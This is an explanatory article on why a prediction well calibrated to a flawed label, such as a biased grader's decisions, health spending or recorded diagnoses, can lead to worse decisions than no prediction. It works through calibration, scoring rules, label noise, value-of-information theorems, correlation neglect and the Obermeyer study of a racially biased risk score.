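# When a well-calibrated prediction of a flawed target is worse than no prediction

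## What does it mean to predict a flawed target well?

A predictive model uses known information to estimate something unknown, such as the chance that a borrower will default, a tumour is malignant, or a candidate will win an election. Developers fit the model to past cases with recorded answers, then test it on other cases from the same records. A model that does well on this test predicts the recorded answers well. The test cannot show whether the model also predicts what its users care about, because that depends on how the recorded answers relate to it.

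### The outcome and the label

Suppose a school wants to know which essays meet its writing standard. It has no direct record of this, but it has several years of one grader's pass-or-fail decisions, and it trains a model to predict them. Whether an essay meets the standard is the *outcome of interest*, written Y, because the school's decision depends on it. The grader's pass or fail is the *label*, written Z, which is the recorded or judged quantity that developers use to train and score the model. If the grader passes long essays too readily and short ones too rarely, the label is a *flawed target*, meaning that it differs systematically from the outcome.

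Graders do seem to have such habits. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) compares how closely human and machine scores followed word count, and describes human raters as tending to confuse length with quality. A correlation with length proves little, since longer essays may also be better. An experiment with identical essays avoids that problem. The education researcher David Quinn described one in *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* (Education Next, 2021). In an online survey, 1,549 teachers rated a short piece of writing, supposedly by a second-grader, that was identical except that the author called his brother either Connor or Dashawn. About 35% of teachers rated the Connor version at grade level or above, compared with about 30% for the Dashawn version. When the same teachers used a rubric with specific criteria, the two versions scored equally well. Teachers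 who know their pupils might behave differently, so the five-point difference doesn't show how large the gap is in classrooms.

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) divide building a decision tool into two steps. In the measurement step, developers choose a recorded quantity, the label, to stand in for the outcome. In the prediction step, they fit a model to that label. Developers can check the prediction on cases held back from training, but they cannot check the measurement this way because nobody has recorded the outcome itself. Guerdan and colleagues therefore recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment proposed by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which developers imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what concerns remain. In the school's case, a perfect model would pass exactly the essays that the grader would pass, including the long, weak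 ones.

Two kinds of AI system raise the same question. Forecasting systems put probabilities on future events, such as the result of an election. The outcome is the event itself, but developers can also train or score the system against a *crowd price*, the probability that a prediction market or a pool of human forecasts implies. A *reward model* predicts which of two AI answers human raters will prefer, and developers use its predictions as a signal for training another AI model. The label is the raters' preference, while the outcome is which answer is actually better, for instance which one is true.

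### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

To see what the usual measures of a good prediction do, suppose the school has 100 short essays and 100 long ones. In each group, 60 meet the standard, so length is unrelated to merit. The grader passes 40 of the short essays and 80 of the long ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model uses only length, though real models use far more information. It gives each short essay a 0.4 chance of passing and each long essay a 0.8 chance.

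A model is *calibrated* if the outcome it predicts happens in a fraction q of the cases to which it gives probability q. The school's model gives short essays a 0.4 probability of passing and long essays 0.8, and the grader passes 40% of the short essays and 80% of the long ones. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated for the grader's decisions, but as predictions of merit, its probabilities are 0.2 too low for short essays and 0.2 too high for long ones.

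A model can also easily be calibrated without being informative. If it gave every essay a probability of 0.6, it would be calibrated for both the grader and merit, since both have an overall rate of 60%. Jessica Hullman notes in a 2024 post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog that several predictors can all be calibrated and still assign different probabilities to the same individual.

*Discrimination* is how well a model ranks cases with the predicted outcome above cases without it. The usual measure, the c statistic or AUROC, is the chance that the model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for a model that cannot discriminate and 1 for a perfect one. The school's model scores 0.71 at separating the essays the grader passed from those the grader failed, but 0.50 at separating essays that meet the standard from those that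 do not.

A model can have good discrimination without good calibration, and vice versa. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examined a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, using data on 894 women. The model had a high c statistic of 0.91, but 23% more tumours were malignant than its probabilities implied. Dividing every probability by 100 would not change the c statistic, because the ranking would stay the same.

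Other measures combine the two. A *scoring rule* sets a penalty for each pairing of a forecast with a result. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, call a rule *proper* if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe, and *strictly proper* if any other report gives them a higher one. The *Brier score* is strictly proper. It is the mean squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 0.7 chance expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting 0.9. The unsquared gap is not proper, because the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1.

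When the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². No forecaster can avoid the p(1 − p) part, and the squared difference is the price of being wrong about p. Everything then turns on which p is meant, the grader's or the standard's:

| | Against the grader's decisions (Z) | Against the standard (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration of the school's model | exact | off by 0.2 in both groups |
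| Discrimination of the school's model | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Brier score of the school's model | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Brier score of a constant 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The model beats a forecast that treats all essays alike when both are scored against the label, but loses to it when they are scored against the outcome. Calling a model "calibrated" or "accurate" is therefore incomplete without saying what it is being scored against. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of criminal courts, where a model that looks accurate about re-arrests may be quite inaccurate about actual crime.

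Using a proper score does not prevent this. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) states the general result that a model gets the best expected score only if its probabilities match the true distribution of the data. The school's data are the grader's decisions. An expert who knew that 60% of short essays meet the standard, and forecast 0.6 for each, would get an expected score of 0.28 against those decisions. The model's forecast of 0.4 gets a better score, 0.24. Training on a proper score therefore moves a model towards the grader's bias, and more effective training moves it closer.

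### Random and systematic error in the label

Almost any human record contains mistakes, and many of them do little lasting harm. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the part of a measurement error that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements. It defines random error as the part that varies unpredictably, and this part is usually assumed to average out to zero. A grader who misreads an essay late at night makes a random error, while a grader who likes long essays makes a systematic one.

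Averaging many raters' scores removes random error but not a bias that all the raters share. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, treats each rater's score as a true score plus a random error with mean zero, so the errors of many raters cancel. With few raters, the remaining error can make a good model look bad. In simulations with scores from 0 to 10 and two raters per essay, a model that predicted every true score perfectly had a correlation of 0.99 with the raters' average when the standard deviation of their errors was 0.25 points, but only 0.80 when it was 3 points. However, Uto describes the true score as the expected score across a whole population of raters. If all of them favor long essays, that preference is part of the true score, and averaging more raters' scores would only estimate it more precisely.

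For pass-or-fail labels there is an exact result. Let a share η of the labels, below one half, flip at random, and let R be a model's real error rate. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, shows that the model will disagree with the faulty labels at the rate

η + (1 − 2η)R.

With 20% of labels flipped, a model with a true error rate of 10% appears to be wrong 26% of the time, and one with a true error rate of 30% appears to be wrong 38% of the time. The better model still has the lower measured error, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, so it can still be identified, but only with more data. In the bound that Diochnos presents, the number of examples that suffices grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the fraction of labels flipped. Compared with clean labels, that is about 2.8 times as many examples at 20% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

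Random flips do distort the probabilities. If an essay has a 0.9 chance of meeting the standard and 20% of labels flip, its chance of being recorded as a pass is 0.74, and more data will not change that. But the distortion follows the same formula for every essay and keeps the essays in the same order, and anyone who knows the flip rate can reverse it.

The grader's liking for long essays is harder to remove, because two explanations would produce the same record of decisions. In one, 60 essays in each group meet the standard and the grader favours length. In the other, 40 of the short essays and 80 of the long ones meet the standard, and the grader is fair. With a million more essays, the school could estimate the two pass rates very precisely but still couldn't tell which explanation is true. Diochnos uses this kind of construction to prove a limit on learning from data that an adversary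 has corrupted. If two different truths generate the same distribution of examples, no algorithm can be right about both. An adversary who controls a little over 9% of the examples can use this to rule out any general guarantee of an error rate below 10%.

Ordinary testing does not expose the problem either. Brodley and Friedl (2011), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, point out that when one mechanism labels all the data, the test cases carry the same systematic errors as the training cases, so high accuracy may mean only that the model has fitted those errors well. Systematic error can therefore raise the measured score of a bad model, whereas random error lowers the score of a good one. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) calls its machine-learning graders more accurate on the assumption that human grades are a reliable ground truth, and warns that high agreement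 with human raters may mean that the grader perpetuates their bias.

### Worse than what?

Calling a prediction harmful means comparing it with a *no-prediction baseline*, which is what people would do without the model. This baseline takes three forms in the cases that follow.

The alternative to using a prediction is often a fixed default action. Van Calster and colleagues describe the default as the decision one would take without any predictive information. In medicine, the reference strategies are to treat everyone or to treat no one. In other settings, the alternative is unaided human judgement, which may draw on information that the model lacks. For reward models, the alternative is the AI model before developers trained it on the reward model's signal.

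The choice of baseline can change the verdict. If the school passes every essay that its model rates above 0.5, it passes all the long essays and none of the short ones, and gets 100 of 200 decisions right. Passing everybody would get 120 right. If favouring length is the grader's only fault, the grader gets 160 right, failing 20 good short essays and passing 20 weak long ones. The model therefore gets 60 fewer decisions right than the grader, even though it predicts the grader's decisions with perfect calibration. A model trained on Y that also used only length would give every essay 0.6, pass them all and get 120 right, so the flawed label accounts for 20 of those 60 decisions. The other 40 are lost because the grader reads the essays, while the model uses only their length.

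In this example, the flawed model is worse than a model of a better target and also worse than no model. The second claim is much stronger, and the first is often true without it. A model trained on a biased label can still contain a lot of information about the outcome, so that replacing the label would improve the model but scrapping the model would make things worse. Under the Brier score, a model that gives the exact probability of Z beats a constant forecast of Y's overall rate only if its mean squared error about Y's probability is smaller than the variance of that probability across cases. This means the bias has to be smaller than the real differences between cases that the model picks up.

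Suppose the long essays in the example really are better, and 75 in 100 of them meet the standard, compared with 45 in 100 of the short ones. The grader still passes 80 in 100 long essays and 40 in 100 short ones. The school's model now scores 0.22 against the standard. A model trained on Y would score slightly better, at 0.2175, but a constant forecast of 0.6 would score 0.24, so the flawed model is worth having.

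The two claims also need different evidence. Researchers can show that a better target would help by running two models on the same cases and comparing them on a closer measure of the outcome. To show that a model is worse than none, they need to know how well people would have done without it, which an organisation may no longer be able to observe once it has adopted the model.

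## When is a calibrated prediction worse than none?

The school's model was perfectly calibrated for the grader's decisions, yet following it got fewer essays right than passing everybody. This result may seem to contradict two well-known theorems, both of which are true. The first is that people who act on calibrated forecasts do at least as well as they would with any fixed action. The second is that free information never makes an ideal reasoner worse off in expectation. Their proofs are short enough that we can see which step fails when the target is flawed.

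### Acting on calibrated forecasts

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of rain each morning, and someone uses it to decide what to do that day. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, consider a user who trusts the forecast completely and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. The user's *external regret* is how much higher their total payoff would have been if they had taken whichever single action would have worked best every day. Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, use a more demanding measure, *swap regret*, which compares the user's payoff with what it would have been if they had replaced one action with another wherever it occurred, for instance by taking an umbrella on every day they left it at home.

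If the forecasts are calibrated, the user has no regret of either kind, a result that Roth and Shi credit to a 1997 paper by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra. To see why, take all the days on which the forecast was q. Because the forecasts are calibrated, it rained on a share q of those days, so the average payoff of an action a on them was

q × u(a, rain) + (1 − q) × u(a, dry),

where u is the payoff. This is exactly what the user calculated when choosing, so no other action would have earned more on those days. The same is true for every value of q. No single action could therefore have earned more over the whole period, and no swap could have either.

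The theorem is appealing in large part because the forecaster doesn't need to know what anyone wants to use the forecasts for. But as Jessica Hullman points out, it assumes that users know nothing about a case except the forecast.

A good Brier score doesn't give the same protection. Kleinberg and colleagues show that optimizing forecasts for a single scoring rule cannot guarantee low regret for every user. Calibration can provide that guarantee, although it isn't strictly necessary. The 2025 paper *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* describes a rain forecaster who gives only four probabilities, 0%, 49%, 51% and 100%, and is slightly wrong about the middle two. Every user would do at least as well with these forecasts as with a perfectly calibrated alternative in the paper.

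### Free information and the ideal reasoner

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof that free information cannot hurt. Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) sets out the proof and traces earlier versions to Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and Hosiasson, a Polish logician.

Suppose an agent must choose among several acts and can first make a free observation with several possible results. Let f(j, k) be the part of act j's expected utility that comes from the possibility that the observation gives result k. Without looking, the agent can only pick the act with the highest total, which is worth

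max over j of [ sum over k of f(j, k) ].

After looking, the agent can pick the best act for each result, which is worth

sum over k of [ max over j of f(j, k) ].

The second amount can't be smaller, because an agent who looks can still pick the same act every time. The second amount is larger unless one act is best, or tied for best, for every result.

*Blackwell's theorem* extends this to comparisons between signals. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, calls one signal a *garbling* of another if somebody could produce it from the other by adding noise, without learning anything more about the world. The theorem says that one signal is at least as useful as another in every decision, whatever the agent's prior beliefs, exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. A signal that carries no information is a garbling of every signal, so having any signal is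 at least as useful as having none. A signal may still have no value for a particular decision. If two possibilities are equally likely and a test is right 75% of the time, a second independent run has no value for somebody who only has to guess which is true, because it either confirms the first result or leaves the two possibilities even.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning*, a 2025 paper on a related problem, lists several conditions for Good's theorem, including that the agent's choice doesn't change the probabilities of the relevant states. The assumption that matters most here is that the agent knows how likely each result is under each hypothesis. For a forecast, this means knowing what the forecast implies about the outcome of interest.

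Hosiasson's 1931 paper, in Torsell's reconstruction, contains two arguments about how more evidence affects a bettor's winnings. One assumes that the bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies of events, and concludes that more evidence makes the actual winnings at least as large as they would be without it. The other drops that assumption and shows only that the winnings the bettor expects are at least as large. Only the second argument applies to someone who reads a forecast of a flawed target as a forecast of the outcome, so they expect to gain from the forecast but may lose.

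### The condition for harm

In the argument about rain, the forecasts were calibrated for the same event that determined the payoff. Now suppose they are calibrated for the label Z, while the payoff depends on the outcome Y. Among cases with forecast q, the outcome happens in some other share, p. The average payoff of action a is then p × u(a, 1) + (1 − p) × u(a, 0), but the user still picks the action that maximizes this formula with q in place of p. That action may not be the best one for those cases, so the proof no longer holds.

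*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves a converse. If trusting a forecast is the best policy in every possible decision, the forecast must be calibrated for the outcome in the payoff. So whenever q and p differ, trusting the forecast is worse than trusting a corrected one in at least one decision. Whether the user would be better off with no forecast still depends on the decision.

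The simplest decision is whether to act on a case or leave it alone. Let acting be worth Y − t, which means a gain of 1 − t if the outcome happens and a loss of t if it doesn't. Acting then breaks even when the true probability equals the decision threshold t. A user who trusts the forecast acts whenever q is at least t, so the average value of following it is

V = E[(p − t) × 1(q ≥ t)],

where 1(q ≥ t) equals 1 for cases with a forecast of at least t and 0 for the rest. Without any forecast, the user could never act, which is worth 0, or always act, which is worth the average of p minus t. The forecast is therefore worse than none when

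V < max(0, E[p] − t).

Someone with records of the outcome can check this fairly easily. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a medical model beats treating nobody exactly when the outcome rate among flagged patients is above t, and beats treating everybody exactly when the rate among unflagged patients is below t. If the overall rate is below t, treating nobody is the better default, so the flagged patients are the ones to check. If it is above t, treating everybody is better, so the unflagged patients are the ones to check.

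Calibration for Y rules out both failures, apart from chance variation in the sample. Every flagged patient has a forecast of at least t, so the rate of Y among them should also be at least t. Similarly, the rate among unflagged patients should be below t. If the forecast is instead calibrated for a flawed label Z, these limits apply only to the rate of Z. The forecast does worse than treating nobody if, among flagged patients, the label overstates the rate of Y by more than the amount by which the rate of Z exceeds t.

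The school's model erred in the other direction. Most essays met the standard, so the better default was to pass them all. The model gave short essays a 0.4 chance of meeting the standard, below the threshold of 0.5, so they failed. But the label understated their chance by 0.2, which means the true figure was 0.6 and the group should have passed.

Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, note that medical researchers have called a model's miscalibration "clinically harmful" if it makes the model worse than treating everybody or nobody. They also apply the term to a model that beats both policies but would do substantially better after recalibration. Under this broader usage, a model can be called clinically harmful even though it is better than no prediction.

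### An informative forecast that does harm

In one hypothetical example, a user applies a threshold of 0.5 to forecasts for 1,000 cases in two equal groups. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated for the label, but the label has the two groups the wrong way round.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 500 | 500 |
| Forecast q, equal to the rate of Z | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| True probability p of Y | 0.3 | 0.6 |
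| Total value of acting on the group | −100 | +50 |

Someone who trusts the forecast acts on group A and loses 500 × (0.5 − 0.3), or 100. Acting on every case would lose only 50, and doing nothing would lose nothing, so the forecast is worse than none for this user.

A user who knows that a forecast of 0.6 means a true probability of 0.3, and that a forecast of 0.3 means 0.6, acts only on group B and gains 50. Good's theorem describes this user. A model trained on the outcome itself, using the same information, could not increase that gain. The forecast distinguishes the two groups perfectly, and all the harm comes from misreading it.

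Some routine checks would miss the problem. The average forecast and the overall rate of Y are both 0.45, so comparing them would show nothing wrong even if somebody had recorded the outcome. The forecast also has a better Brier score against the label than a constant forecast of 0.45.

The harm also depends on the user's threshold. People with a threshold of 0.3 or lower act on every case, and people with one above 0.6 act on none. Both make the same decisions they would make by following the better default. Everyone in between acts on group A alone and does worse than with no forecast. So a developer who doesn't know what users will do with a prediction can't say in general whether a given bias is harmful.

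A user may not know whether the label is faithful or reversed, and can't find out from the recorded labels. Suppose the user thinks the label is faithful with probability w and otherwise reversed. Following the forecast gains 50 if the label is faithful and loses 100 if it is reversed, so the expected value is 50w − 100(1 − w), which is positive only if w is above two-thirds. If w is below one-third, doing the opposite of what the forecast recommends is worthwhile. In between, it is best to ignore the forecast.

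A user may not be able to put a number on w. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) studies what information is worth when the evidence supports a set of probability distributions. One cautious rule ranks each policy by its worst expected result across the set. In this example, following the forecast and reversing it could each lose 100, while doing nothing loses 0, so a user with this rule would ignore the forecast, and it would neither help nor harm them.

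### Flawed targets that do no harm

Many errors in a forecast don't change any decision. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an example in which half the forecasts of rain are 0.4 and half are 0.6, while the true frequencies are 0.2 and 0.8. Each forecast is off by 0.2, but it is on the same side of 0.5 as the true frequency. A user who carries an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 0.5 therefore makes the same decisions as someone who knows the true frequencies. The arithmetic would be the same if 0.4 and 0.6 were calibrated for a flawed label. With 1,000 cases and the payoffs used above, following these forecasts would be worth +150, the same as following the true probabilities.

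A user with a threshold of 0.7 would never act, even in the cases with a true probability of 0.8, where acting would be worthwhile. They would still do no worse than with no forecast, because the average probability is 0.5 and doing nothing is the better default.

The same is true of any label that only understates the differences between cases. Suppose every forecast lies between the case's true probability of Y and the overall rate of Y. If t is above the overall rate, any case with a forecast of at least t has a true probability at least as high as its forecast, so acting on it is worthwhile. If t is at or below the overall rate, any case with a forecast below t has a true probability no higher than its forecast, so leaving it alone is right. Either way, using the forecast is at least as good as following the better default.

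Random errors in the label don't quite fit this pattern, because they pull probabilities towards 0.5 rather than the overall rate. If 20% of diagnoses are flipped at random, patients with a 0.8 chance of an illness will have a recorded rate of 0.68. A clinic that took 0.68 at face value and had a treatment threshold of 0.7 would treat none of these patients, although treating them all would be worthwhile. Even random error can therefore make a forecast worse than none if nobody corrects for it.

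Two measures of forecast error, when computed against Y, show how much worse a forecast can be than a corrected version of itself and how much worse it can be than no forecast. Hu and Wu's *Calibration Decision Loss* is the most that any user, with payoffs between 0 and 1, could gain from having the forecasts recalibrated. The *U-calibration* error of Kleinberg and colleagues is the most that any user could gain by switching to the best constant forecast. A forecaster who says 0.25 on days that always turn out dry and 0.75 on days that always turn out wet has a U-calibration error of zero, because no user would be better off without the forecasts, even though recalibration would help some.

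Correcting a forecast can also make decisions worse if the correction uses the wrong labels. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) reports a test of language models used as judges. The models accepted an answer when their confidence was at least 0.5 and otherwise abstained, which carried a penalty. Adjusting their confidence scores to fit labels from other domains kept the answers in the same order but pushed many scores below 0.5. The share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the expected loss rose from 0.507 to 0.728. This shows that the adjusted scores were worse than the original ones, but not that they were worse than having no judge.

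*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) proves that adding a variable to a model can improve its predictions of the label while worsening its predictions of the outcome. This generally happens when, among cases that otherwise look alike, the variable rises with the outcome but falls with the label, or the reverse. If the label is just the outcome plus independent noise, more information generally helps. Developers can use their data to compute how the variable relates to the label, but they have to make assumptions about how it relates to the outcome. The theorem compares a complex model with a simpler one, so it doesn't show that either is worse than having no model.

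Even a forecast that is calibrated for the outcome protects its users only on average, and Hoessly notes that it can still do worse than a default within a subgroup. If a forecast of 0.6 covers equal numbers of patients with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, a clinic with a treatment threshold of 0.5 will treat them all. Treating everyone is worthwhile overall, but it loses 0.2 for each patient whose true probability is 0.3.

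### Counting the same evidence twice

A prediction can also do harm because people who consult it often have other evidence. Suppose somebody thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening and will act only if the chance is above 80%. They see a prediction market price of 70% and adopt it as their estimate. Then they consult an AI system, which also gives 70% because it has copied the price.

The second 70% contains no new information, so the user should stay at 70%. Moving from 50% to 70% multiplies the odds by 7/3. A user who mistakes the second 70% for independent evidence applies this multiplier twice, which turns even odds into 49 to 9, or about 84%, and acts. If the price was right, acting has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.8, a loss of 0.1. Without the AI forecast, the user would have done nothing and lost nothing, so the forecast left them worse off even though it was as well calibrated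 as the price.

*Correlation neglect* is treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they share a source. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models it and gives medical examples. In one, a disease affects 0.1% of people, and a doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't. A single flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, and two independent flags mean 83.1%. But if the AI system flags exactly the patients the doctor flags, two flags still mean 6.5%. A doctor who took them for independent evidence and treated everyone with two flags would be treating a group in which more than 93% don't have the disease.

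The general result in Amin and colleagues divides the effect of AI assistance into two parts. For squared error and a family of similar losses,

gain from assistance = marginal value of the AI's information − behavioral penalty.

The marginal value is how much an ideal reasoner who already had the person's information would gain from also seeing the AI's. By Good's theorem, it is never negative. The behavioral penalty is the expected loss from the gap between what that ideal reasoner would do and what the person does. Assistance makes decisions worse than the person's unaided judgement when the penalty is larger than the marginal value. That baseline is usually harder to beat than a fixed default.

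To calculate the two parts, the model treats the world as a large pool of small, independent clues about an unknown quantity. The person sees some of the clues and the AI sees others, and each averages what they see. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Precision, the inverse of variance, measures how much somebody knows. Let s be the precision of everything the person knows without the AI, including prior knowledge, and a the precision of the AI's estimate. Alone, the person has an expected squared error of 1/s. If they combine the AI's estimate with their own as though the two were independent, the error is

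1/(s + a) + 2λa/(s + a)².

The first term is what the error would be if the two estimates really were independent, and the second is the cost of overlap. Comparing this with 1/s gives a simple rule, which is that assistance helps exactly when

a > (2λ − 1)s.

If less than half of the AI's information is redundant, the right-hand side is negative, and assistance always helps. If more than half is redundant, assistance helps only if the AI is precise enough, and a less precise AI makes the person's decisions worse. The paper also compares both arrangements with letting the AI decide alone. The table shows which of the three does best when the person's prior knowledge and observations each have a precision of 1, so s is 2.

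| Overlap | Who decides best as the AI's precision rises |
|---|---|
| Low (0.45) | The person with AI up to 1.55, then the AI alone |
| Intermediate (0.67) | The person alone up to 0.68, the person with AI up to about 1.10, then the AI alone |
| High (0.85) | The person alone up to 1, then the AI alone |

With high overlap, a person who neglects the correlation never does best with assistance. If the AI's precision is 0.8 and the overlap is 0.85, the person's expected squared error is 0.50 alone and 0.53 with the AI. An ideal reasoner with the same two sources would have an error of 0.49. The AI's information can therefore reduce the person's error by about 0.01, but misusing it results in an error about 0.04 higher than the ideal reasoner's.

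These results come from a model, so they show that harm is possible without showing how common it is. They also assume that the AI's estimate is centered on the truth, so the conclusion that a sufficiently precise AI should decide alone doesn't apply to an AI that very precisely predicts a flawed label.

### Why models of human judgement overlap with their users

Accuracy scores don't show how much a prediction overlaps with what its user already knows. Liang gives an example of two noisy measurements of the same quantity, one noisier than the other. If the noisier one is a copy of the better one with extra noise, it adds nothing for someone who has already seen the better one. If its errors are independent, it adds something. Each measurement's accuracy is the same in both cases, so testing the measurements separately can't show which case applies.

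When a model's labels are human judgements, its predictions are likely to overlap a lot with its users' knowledge. The people who produced the labels used some features of each case and ignored others, and the model gets better at predicting their judgements by relying on the features they used. A feature they ignored won't help it much, even if that feature strongly predicts the outcome, unless it is related to one they used. If the model's users have similar training to these raters and see similar cases, they will mostly look at the same features. The model will then largely repeat what they already know and leave out what they are missing.

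Better technology may not solve this. Amin and colleagues show that if an AI draws more clues at random from the same pool, the overlap with the clues people already use stays about the same, because the AI picks up redundant and new clues in constant proportions. The overlap can change if the AI gets a different kind of data, such as data from a new sensor, or if people change what they pay attention to. Amin and colleagues therefore recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss.

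The problem is worse when the model's users share the raters' bias. Suppose a new teacher at the school also favors long essays. 60% of essays meet the standard, whatever their length, but the teacher gives a long one an 80% chance. The model, trained on the old grader's decisions, also predicts 80%. If the teacher treats this as independent confirmation, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to about 10.7 to 1, a probability of 91%. The true probability is still 60%, and the agreement comes entirely from a mistake the teacher and the old grader share.

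## What goes wrong when an institution's records stand in for what it wants to know?

The school and its grader were invented, but hospitals and courts rely on labels with the same weakness. Their files record spending, diagnoses and arrests. Developers train models on these records because they are plentiful, while nobody has a complete record of who was ill or who committed a crime.

### Health spending and the need for care

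Many American health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial risk scores to help choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

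The hospital wanted to know who had the greatest health needs, but the score predicted total medical spending in the coming year. It used the previous year's insurance claims and left out race. It was about equally well calibrated for predicting spending by Black and White patients. At the median score, spending went on to average $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

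However, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

This gap in illness follows from a gap in spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients, so a Black patient with the same expected cost as a White patient is likely to be sicker. Predicting cost more accurately would not close the gap in illness, because the spending itself differs.

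Everybody in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other explanations, including poor transport, the demands of work and child care, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Black patients also had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Comparing average spending would have hidden the problem, because Black patients were much sicker and so cost more overall than White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540.

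The researchers tested how this affected access to the programme by simulating the replacement of healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Predicting cost was a normal choice. The programme was partly meant to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. For a health system that only wanted to forecast its spending, cost would be the right target. But Obermeyer and colleagues argue that these programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations in health, and that they increase some kinds of spending, such as primary care.

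The researchers then trained three models of their own that differed only in the label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the last predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% of risk.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
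|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models perform fairly similarly by the usual measures, and a developer could have defended any of the labels. But the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group nearly doubles from the first model to the last.

After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's developer, the developer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The developer and the researchers then kept the same inputs and training process but had the algorithm predict an index of health and cost instead of future cost alone. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. They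 began working on a better predictor of health, which they hoped to include in a future version of the algorithm.

A count of chronic conditions is also a record, though, and it includes only conditions that have been diagnosed. In this study, Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year compared with 4.9), and so fewer routine chances to be diagnosed. If that left more of their illnesses unrecorded, the true gap in health was larger than the measured one.

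### Diagnoses and disease

Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer described this problem in 2017, in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* Their example was a model for predicting strokes. A hospital wants to know who will have a stroke, but its records show who was diagnosed with one. Some of the strongest predictors of a diagnosis were unsurprising, such as an earlier stroke or a history of cardiovascular disease. Others, including accidental injuries, colon cancer screening and sinusitis, are not obvious causes of stroke. They probably predicted a diagnosis because people with these entries in their records go to the doctor.

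A stroke has to pass through several steps before it becomes a label. The patient must seek care, and then a doctor must suspect a stroke, order a test and read it correctly. Leaving aside false diagnoses, the chance of a recorded stroke is

P(stroke) × P(seeks care, given a stroke) × P(diagnosed, given a stroke and seeking care).

Suppose two groups of people each have a 2% risk of stroke. In the first group, 90% of those who have a stroke seek care, and doctors diagnose 90% of those who do. In the second, 60% seek care and doctors diagnose 80% of them. The rates of recorded stroke are 1.62% and 0.96%. A model that predicted the records perfectly would rate the first group's risk about 70% higher, although the true risks are equal. It would underrate people who seldom see a doctor, or whose doctors seldom test them.

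Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, found that doctors in Florida were roughly twice as likely to miss a stroke in a Black patient as in other patients, mostly because they tested Black patients less often. The researchers could measure this because later evidence can show that a patient had a stroke even when the first diagnosis was wrong. A developer could use the same evidence to build a better label than the original diagnosis, though emergency department records would still leave out people who never came in.

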